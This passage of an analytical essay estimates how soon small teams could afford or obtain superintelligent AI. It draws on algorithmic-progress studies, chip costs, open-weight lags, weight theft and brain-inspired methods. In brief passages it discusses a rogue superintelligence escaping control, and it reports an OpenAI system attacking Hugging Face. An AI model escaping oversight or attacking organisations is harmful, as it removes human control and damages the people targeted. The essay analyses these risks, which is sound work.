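Rates like these are hard to reconcile with how little the basic design of language models has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 work in much the same way, but they came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient. Ho thinks better training data explains a good part of the difference in efficiency. Another part may come from improvements that help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

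The main evidence for such scale-dependent improvements comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). Ho's threefold rate adds up to a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, and they looked for the inventions responsible. They trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to make up for the loss. Most components were worth less than a factor of two. They also compared today's standard design, the transformer, with the LSTM, the usual type of language model before 2017. All the changes together were worth a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for things they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

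They then trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million weights to 29 million. Increasing compute tenfold removed about 19% of a transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of an LSTM's, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor standard, and 29 times as much to reach the best standard they compared. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute used by a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

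The other improvement that depended on scale came around 2022, when developers learned that they had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Correcting this contributed another factor of 3.7 in a run of that size. All other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. In a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of inventions might have contributed a factor of about 20, less than the 32 that cheaper chips would have brought.

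Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate very far from their data. Their final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the largest runs were roughly a hundred thousand times smaller than the one they draw conclusions about. If the difference between the two slopes is up to 25% larger or smaller than they measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. Their analysis also stops at 2023 and leaves out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened. Ho points out that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

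The study's small runs are far smaller than anything a small team would attempt today, so its results don't mean that small teams gain almost nothing from better methods. A $10 million run would be nearly 400 times the size of the study's typical run for 2023, and a team running one already gets the full benefit of transformers. But the next big invention might help mainly in runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. The slopes above give a rough idea of how much smaller the team's benefit could be. They imply that the transformer's advantage grows as the 0.39 power of the size of the run, so a run a hundredth as large gets about a sixth of the benefit. Grok 4's run was about a hundred times larger than what the $10 million team can afford.

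Finding the methods may be harder than using them. Henry Josephson, in an essay for Epoch AI, describes tests in which improvements that work at any scale cut the computing power needed for a small model by a factor of 3.5, whereas the transformer had cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 for large ones. Some of the best ideas look useless in a small experiment. When researchers introduced a memory-saving technique called multi-query attention in 2019, they tried it mainly on models so small that memory was no problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Only a team that has to invent its own methods faces this difficulty, since other teams can read about a technique after its value is known.

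*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for an extreme case of scale dependence. The usual assumption is that capability equals the quality of the algorithms times the training compute, *A* × *T*. In the extreme case, it would be min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so once *A* is larger than *T*, better algorithms don't help a developer until it gets more compute. For example, if *A* goes from 10 to 1,000, a developer with *T* = 10 gains nothing, but one with *T* = 1,000 becomes a hundred times more capable.

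The same paper also suggests another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they knew compute was growing. If so, scale dependence partly reflects what researchers chose to work on. Researchers who expected a ban or a chip shortage to limit their compute for years would look for methods that suit small runs, and they might find some. Scale dependence would then protect less against small teams under a ban than it now appears to.

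Progress in training data is more encouraging for a small team. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that size, better text improved efficiency by a factor of 12 over the period, and better recipes by only 3.7. Together they improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year. Anyone can download these collections, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones. But most of the newer collections come from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much filtering it again can help.

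Their rate is close to the one Gundlach and colleagues' work implies for small runs, which is a factor of 76 in eleven years, or 1.48 times a year. Both results come from tiny models, so they may be too low for a $10 million run. They are still the best evidence for the slow end of the range, because both teams ran controlled experiments instead of inferring a rate from other people's models.

### Chips, and what old models cost now

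Progress in hardware is slower and less controversial. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or about 1.4 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 1.3 times a year, from Epoch AI's data. Both rates describe long-run trends in what a dollar buys, and prices can still rise for shorter periods, as the rent of an H100 did in the past year.

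Retraining an old model shows the combined effect of both trends. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has retrained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019. He estimates that the original run used 32 of Google's chips for a week at $8 an hour each, or $43,000 in total. In early 2026 he reported matching GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests in three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year. If chips improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, better methods and data account for the remaining factor of 1.8, which is not far above Patel and Han's rate.

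Costs fell somewhat faster in two other cases. Pilz and colleagues cite a standard image-recognition task that cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, which is a factor of 3.2 a year.

All three are slower than the 4.2 times a year you get by multiplying Ho's threefold rate by 1.4 for chips, and far slower than the 22 or more you get from MIRI's rates. They may understate the pace for a more advanced ability, since all three are for fairly easy targets. They also provide little evidence about the years since 2023, when reasoning models and distillation became common. But they are based on what people paid or, in Mosaic's case, what it said it could charge, and anyone who uses a rate of 16 or 60 in a forecast should explain why these costs fell so much more slowly.

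### Falling costs help everyone

Cheaper training helps large companies as well as small teams. Better chips and algorithms have what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect, meaning that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can afford it. They also have a performance effect, meaning that a given investment buys more performance. If training becomes ten times more efficient, a team with $10 million can do what used to take $100 million, but a company with $1 billion can do what would have taken $10 billion, so the team is no closer to catching up.

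In practice the company gets further ahead, because it also raises its spending. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while cheaper chips let a fixed budget buy only 1.4 times as much each year. The ratio between the two therefore grows about 3.6-fold a year. The company may also keep its best methods to itself.

A lead does shrink where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate for over twenty years, so a bigger budget gives no advantage on that task. Nobody knows whether general intelligence has such a ceiling, or how far above human level it would be.

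Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models of the largest investors and spread afterwards. The access effect matters most for a rogue superintelligence, because the system only needs to be capable enough to escape control, even if other systems are better. A frontier company's lead gives everyone else time to prepare, and perhaps better tools for defence, but it doesn't stop a small team from eventually reaching the same level.

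### How long a small team would have to wait

If both trends are steady, it takes a single formula to work out when a small team can afford a given ability:

years to wait = ln(*R* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*a* × *p*)

*R* is the training compute needed for the ability with today's methods, and *B* is the amount the team can afford today. *a* is the yearly gain from better methods and data, and *p* is the yearly gain in price-performance. For the lag behind a frontier company, *R* is instead the compute used to train the first system with that ability, and *B* is the amount a small team could afford on the day that system appeared.

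In the table below, *B* is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount $10 million buys at October's prices, and *p* is 1.4. The two values of *R* are illustrations, not estimates of what a superintelligence needs. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2027 and 10³⁰ in about 2030.

| Yearly gain from methods and data | Basis | Wait for 10²⁸ FLOP | Wait for 10³⁰ FLOP |
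|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times | tenfold in eleven years, slightly more than Gundlach and colleagues measured directly in small runs | 14 years | 22 years |
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, small runs | 9.7 years | 15 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 2.4 years | 3.9 years |
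| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

The rate of progress affects the wait more than the computing requirement does. Raising the requirement a hundredfold adds only about three years at the threefold rate, whereas going from the fastest rate to the slowest makes the wait eight times longer. The team's budget matters even less. At the threefold rate, having $100 million instead of $10 million shortens the wait by 1.6 years, and using three-quarters to nine-tenths of the compute budget on experiments and failed attempts lengthens it by 1 to 1.6 years.

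The costs of the reproduced models fell by a total of 2.5 to 3.8 times a year, which suggests a wait of 6 to 8 years for 10²⁸ FLOP and 9 to 13 years for 10³⁰ FLOP. These are the most cautious estimates based on real prices, and they are still well short of several decades.

The formula also gives the current lag, at least in compute. If the largest run so far took 3 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a team with $10 million could match the result in about four and a half to five years at the threefold rate, or in about two years at MIRI's median. The lag is growing, and at the threefold rate it increases by almost eleven months for each year that frontier runs grow fivefold.

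For the wait to last thirty years, chips and methods together would have to improve by a factor of less than 1.3 a year for an ability that needs 10²⁸ FLOP, 1.5 for 10³⁰ FLOP, and 1.9 for the Direct Approach's 10³³ FLOP. The lowest of these limits is about the rate at which chips alone improve now. All three are below the GPT-2 case's rate of 2.5 times a year. So anyone who expects a wait of decades must think that a superintelligence needs enormously more compute than 10³³ FLOP, or that one of the formula's assumptions will fail.

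One of those assumptions is that outsiders can use the better methods. If every improvement stayed secret for two years, the wait at the threefold rate would grow by only a year and a half. Permanent secrecy would lengthen it much more, because the team would have to rely on cheaper chips alone and would wait 23 years for 10²⁸ FLOP and 36 for 10³⁰.

So far, many efficient methods have not stayed secret. All of Patel and Han's recipes and text collections are public, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published models that are among the most efficient for their abilities. A small team has access to what these much larger companies publish. But the frontier companies have a strong commercial reason to reveal less as their methods become more valuable, and a method that leads to superintelligence would be the most valuable of all.

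The formula also assumes that the trends continue. If chip rents stopped falling, the two waits at the threefold rate would grow from 5.3 and 8.5 years to 6.9 and 11. A tenfold rise in rents, as in Dwarkesh's scenario, would add 1.6 years if rents then resumed falling at their usual pace.

A halt in algorithmic progress would matter far more. If methods improve threefold a year for five years and then stop, the wait for 10²⁸ FLOP hardly changes, because the team is nearly there by then, but the wait for 10³⁰ grows from 8.5 years to 20. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. If much of the measured progress comes from using the same few inventions in ever larger runs, progress will slow when companies run short of chips, electricity or money for larger runs. Researchers would then turn to small-scale methods, which might make up for some of the slowdown,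 but nobody has tried this on a large scale.

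## Could a small team start from a released or stolen model?

A small team that trains its own model on a budget of $10 million will be roughly two to five years behind the largest training runs. But if a bigger developer publishes a model's weights, the team can download them the same day and be only as far behind as that developer, which so far has meant a gap of months.

A team that downloads a released model also avoids the cost of its whole development, which is more than the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would cost about $19 million at October's H100 prices. If final runs take up the same share of DeepSeek's compute as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole development effort would cost between $84 million and $200 million in compute alone.

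### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its capabilities index, which combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

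"Not clearly better" is a standard generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as matching the closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

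The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked only at hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. In one network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Its tests of models from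 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

Later measurements don't settle whether the lag is shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Barry reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested, was 6-7 months behind in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Raschka (2026) found a shorter lag using an index of general ability (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

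In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend in the shrinking gap on one popular index and found that, by coincidence, it reached zero on exactly that day. Dborin rightly didn't believe the result, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months the whole time.

All these figures probably understate the real lag. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. A comparison of publicly available models leaves it out. Raschka notes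 that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

The lag may also grow soon. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. They have rented Nvidia chips in other Asian countries, and many people believe they have distilled American models, though several of the companies deny it. Renting chips and distilling models have both become harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter US rules on renting chips to Chinese customers and new defences against distillation at Anthropic. It estimates that the lag could reach nine months, but gives no calculation.

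### What does it take to run one?

To run a model at a useful speed, a team mainly needs enough fast memory to hold its weights:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers can usually compress each weight to half a byte with little loss of quality. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the table below uses October's rent of $2.74 an hour. Raschka's catalogue of models lists Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as examples of models with at least two trillion weights. The last row is a hypothetical model a hundred times larger.

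| Model | Weights | Memory | H100s to hold it | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 | $24,000 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 7 | $170,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 trillion or more | 1,000 GB | 13 | $310,000 |
| A hundred times Kimi K3 | 200 trillion | 100,000 GB | 1,250 | $30 million |

The actual requirements are somewhat higher, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, so four would be enough for two trillion weights. Either way, even the poorest small team could run the best open-weight models of late 2026, and the richest could run a model a hundred times larger for about three years.

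The models are also cheap to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens of work in a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At GLM-5.2's price, $1 million pays for about two trillion tokens, which is about as much text as twenty million books.

Some models even run on a gaming computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. This may no longer hold. On a widely used index in late 2026, Qwen 3.8-27B scored 20, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. These scores are hard to convert into a lag in months, especially since the company behind the index had just changed its tests. But a team that can rent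 a server doesn't need to wait for a model that fits on one chip.

### Would anyone publish a superintelligence?

A small team would have a superintelligence a few months after the leaders only if a developer that had built one published its weights. The measured lag covers models that companies chose to publish, so it is poor evidence about whether they would publish a superintelligence.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. AISI also points out that developers can't withdraw the copies afterwards. A company that published a superintelligence's weights would therefore have put it beyond anyone's control before a small team got involved.

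Releases of some kind will probably continue. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese developers have kept releasing models, despite speculation since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that Beijing would force them to stop. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, said the country must encourage open source. Open weights help companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai compete with richer American rivals, because customers can run and adapt the models themselves. The releases also give China influence abroad. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch, which turned out to be an adaptation of DeepSeek-V3. The developers of Singapore's flagship model started from Alibaba's Qwen.

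Companies outside China also publish model weights. Amazon published Ergo's in December 2026, and Meta and the French company Mistral have published many models, though neither had the leading open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. Open models also have legitimate uses in defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's system attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

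But several of these developers have started to limit what they release. Meta's Llama models were once the best-known open-weight models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own interface. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot still release models, but they weakened the hacking abilities of their latest ones before releasing them. Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview late in the year.

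The Chinese government is also preparing to restrict foreign access to the country's top models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) describes meetings about export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October the government proposed export controls on the weights of advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion weights and a place among the world's top ten models. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a tenth of that compute, but Kimi K3 already has at least two trillion weights.

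The draft is less strict than it sounds, because it exempts open-source technology that is already public, and the government promises automatic licences for some open-source exports. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing wants the power to stop open releases but doesn't intend to use it now. That seems right, but a government that already considers restricting a model that is good at hacking would have far stronger reasons to restrict a superintelligence that outperforms its own scientists and generals.

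However, other companies can still release similar models. Five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that comparable models had arrived, and that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this warning. Government testers had been less impressed by slightly older open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and The Decoder describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 was also far behind. Still, withholding Mythos Preview seems to have delayed the spread of its abilities by only months.

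The more developers reach a given level, the harder it is to rely on all of them not to publish their models. Suppose that ten companies can each build a dangerous model and each has a 10% chance of publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Their decisions wouldn't really be independent, because a law or a frightening accident could stop most of them at once, and a superintelligence would probably frighten people more than any model has so far.

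A company or government seems unlikely to give such a system away knowingly. A developer is more likely to publish a model without realising how capable it is, or how capable others could make it with further training.

### Could a small team steal one?

A small team could get ahead of the public by stealing a model that the developer never meant to publish. The lag would then depend on the developer's security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public assessment of that security. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and sorts possible attackers into five groups.

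The groups differ in how much they can put into a single operation. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The third group has about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, and is comparable to a criminal gang. The fourth has about a hundred people, $10 million and the backing of a capable state, and the fifth has a thousand people and up to $1 billion. RAND defines five security levels, each of which should stop most attacks by the corresponding group. RAND thought protection against the strongest states would take much more investment over several years.

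A small team belongs roughly in the third group. It may have more than $1 million to spend, but it lacks a spy agency's access to communications networks and protection from arrest. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had strengthened its security enough to protect its weights against criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It explicitly did not claim to be safe from sophisticated insiders or from states that specifically targeted it. If that claim is accurate and other companies do the same, a small team would usually fail to steal a frontier model without inside help. However, Anthropic was describing its own defences, and a team would need to find only one company with weaker security.

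The best-known leaks so far happened without hacking, after developers had given their weights to outsiders. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. A developer that keeps a superintelligence on its own machines avoids this risk, though its employees could still leak the weights.

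RAND also defined its groups on the assumption that people do the work, which is becoming outdated as AI improves. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks on a web browser, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Ten people with such a model might be able to do what used to take a much larger group.

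Developers have the same tools as attackers, and often better ones. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A company that owned a superintelligence could presumably use it to protect the model's weights. The most dangerous period may therefore come before superintelligence, when models are already very good at cyberattacks but companies haven't yet fixed their systems.

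### What if the model falls short of superintelligence?

If the team can get only a weaker model, and improving it takes more training of the same kind, the head start is small. A superintelligence that needed 10²⁸ FLOP would take about a thousand times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, so starting from that model would save the team about 0.1% of the compute.

Starting from a released or stolen model saves a lot of time only if the model is already close to superintelligence. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and chips improve at their usual pace, a model trained with half the necessary compute shortens the team's wait by about six months. A model trained with 90% of it shortens the wait by 1.6 years.

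But some improvements cost far less than the original training. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 133 on the capabilities index. DeepSeek then trained it to reason at length before answering. The May 2025 version of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 142 after a total of 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That nine-point gain was larger than the eight-point gap between open-weight models and the frontier in early 2026. The additional compute would cost about $1.4 million at October's prices, or perhaps a few times that, since this kind of training uses chips less efficiently.

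DeepSeek's R1 is the best evidence that a small team could do a lot with somebody else's model, but DeepSeek isn't a small team. It also had to work out how to train R1 after OpenAI had shown that a reasoning model was possible. A small team would still need experiments, training environments and people who know what to try, even if the downloaded model did part of the research. Nobody knows whether any existing model could be turned into a superintelligence as cheaply.

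If there is such a step, a frontier company will probably find it first, because it has models at least as good and far more compute for experiments. The small team would need an idea that the companies had missed or decided not to use. But published weights remain available indefinitely, so many teams can try, and they can keep trying for years as chips get cheaper and new methods appear.

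## Could a different kind of AI need far less computing power?

Most cost estimates so far assume that superintelligence will come from large language models or something that learns much as they do. The estimates would not apply if it came from a sufficiently different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety with a focus on how the brain learns, makes the fullest case that it will. He thinks somebody will eventually find a method that lets a small team train a superintelligence on a few chips, and that the rest of the world will get almost no warning.

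### From the brain to a box in a basement

The argument starts from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 GPU can draw 700. A child has heard about 100 million words by age 13, and DeepSeek-V3's training text was over 100,000 times longer. Yet people start companies and invent new sciences, so general intelligence is possible with little power and little text.

Byrnes also thinks the design behind this must be fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of some 100 million repeating units of much the same design. He believes it starts out more or less blank and learns nearly everything by one general method. If so, engineers only need to discover how the brain learns, rather than copy everything an adult brain contains.

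He then argues that language models lack this method. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but not much further. People can go further, as when deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy made up their own, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on text without grammar would ever do the same, and he expects no amount of extra scale or clever tooling to fix the problem.

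He thinks the missing method is most likely to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code freely. Once a mature version was public, it would be within reach of the tens of thousands of actors he has in mind.

He guesses that training a human-level system would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. He has in mind OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or $39,000 of computing at October's prices. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s would need two months for 2 × 10²² FLOP, so his figures aren't quite consistent, but even a small team with very little money could afford either amount of computing.

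Byrnes thinks the jump would also be sudden. He estimates that turning a method that looks irrelevant into a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over 0 to 2 calendar years. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems and people spend millions of person-years on the same progress. Byrnes's estimate is lower because he thinks a new method won't get much notice until it can do something language models can't. Language models can already do a lot, so most of the hard work would be over by then. He compares this to AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its makers needed a great deal of ingenuity to build a program that could teach itself to play like a skilled human, and very little more to get far beyond that.

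The brain shows that an efficient general learner can exist, but not that a computer chip can run one with little computing power, that people will soon discover how to build one, or that the last stage of development will be short. Byrnes presents his numbers for these as guesses, and he bases his compute estimate on his own views about what the brain is doing.

### Do language models lack something?

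Many researchers agree with Byrnes that language models won't be enough. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He argues that a system that learns mainly by predicting text never acquires a proper model of the physical world, and so can't plan reliably in it. In 2022 he proposed an alternative that learns largely from video. It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen rather than every pixel of the next frame, so it can ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of individual leaves.

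LeCun, however, thinks children learn from a lot of data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much as the largest language models get from text. If that visual data is what makes children intelligent, a machine that learns like a child might need a lot of computing power to process all the video. But children born blind also grow up to be intelligent, so the quantity of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

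His record is a reason for caution. In January 2022 he said that no model trained purely on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly little more than a year later. Recent results also count against Byrnes's idea of a ceiling near existing human knowledge. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists achievements of current systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. New mathematics is hard to explain as imitation. No AI system is known to have passed a tougher test that Byrnes proposed, which is to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

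Genewein and colleagues nevertheless see a fairly broad consensus that today's methods won't reach human-level AI without additions. They name four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could run in parallel: more scale, a new paradigm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. They separate true paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure, from "evolutions" of the current approach, such as better long-term memory and the ability to keep learning after training. Many researchers are already working on these evolutions with frontier-scale models. A true shift might greatly improve data or energy efficiency, but Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict and give no date for one.

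A small team's prospects depend heavily on whether superintelligence requires a few additions to language models or a different method. If it requires only additions, large companies are well placed to find them, and the finished system will still need an expensive language model underneath. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* who has modelled other parts of the brain expects roughly this. The reader thinks the cortex does much the same kind of thing as a language model, and that today's AI lacks an equivalent of the older regions below it. Small teams might still succeed by attaching a published addition to a downloaded model, but they would depend on other people's models, and the basement scenario requires a method that works without them.

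### Two discoveries on cheap hardware

Small groups have changed the direction of AI research before. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network called AlexNet in an annual contest to label photographs. AlexNet's five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Krizhevsky had trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards. Its success persuaded most of the field to switch to neural networks.

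Eight people, nearly all of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017. Their paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, was about machine translation, and they trained their largest model on eight chips in three and a half days.

| | AlexNet (2012) | Transformer (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3 | 8 |
| Chips for the final model | 2 gaming cards | 8 data-centre chips |
| Training time | 5 to 6 days | 3.5 days |
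| Training compute | about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Price of that compute in October 2026 | about $1 | about $45 |

A handful of people with cheap equipment can find a method that transforms the field. Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that no experiment for the transformer paper had used more than 64 chips.

But both groups built on earlier work. LeCun had trained networks of AlexNet's general type in the late 1980s, and other researchers had introduced attention, the transformer's central mechanism, in 2014. AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which came from a project led by Fei-Fei Li that had paid tens of thousands of people online to sort pictures. The transformer group had Google's data, software and staff to draw on. A small team today can get much of this free, so it starts from a better position than the Toronto group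 did in 2012.

Later developments make the basement scenario look less plausible. Google bought the Toronto group's newly formed company within months, reportedly for $44 million. In 2015 Microsoft got the error rate in the contest down to 3.6%, better than a rough estimate of 5% for humans. Getting from the breakthrough to human level at this one narrow task had taken three years and the arrival of several large companies. The transformer's benefits took longer to arrive. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 14,000 times the compute used for the original transformer, and GPT-4 with nearly 900,000 times the original amount. The hardware the transformer's inventors used could not have trained either model.

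Byrnes points out that the five years between the first large language models and GPT-4 included a lot of work that a method needing less compute wouldn't require, such as building huge data centres and training a generation of engineers to use them. That follows if the new method needs little compute from beginning to end. But AlexNet and the transformer took little compute to discover and then kept improving with more, so they support only his claim that a new method could be discovered with little compute.

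Both examples were also chosen with hindsight, because they succeeded. Hinton published another new design in 2017, the capsule network, which attracted great interest and gave good results on small images but never replaced the older designs on large ones. Many other ideas that looked promising in small models have failed in large ones, and a researcher in a basement would need expensive tests to find out whether his idea would succeed.

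### Have the big gains depended on scale?

If the next major AI invention depends on scale as much as the transformer does, a small team could discover it but lack the computing power to make full use of it.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that the core learning method behind language models has become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, a gain of roughly 30% a year. This excludes gains from the transformer itself, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text, and better data. To him, the estimate suggests that once researchers have a method, they soon get close to the best it can do. If so, a new method would mature quickly, and the jump to superintelligence would be short.

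This reading is reasonable but has little evidence behind it. The estimate relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and that an analogy with them is weak evidence anyway. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute most of the gains to many small improvements that add up, and only a minor part to breakthroughs like the transformer. If a brain-like method also needs a long series of refinements, people with large budgets could work on it for years before it becomes cheap.

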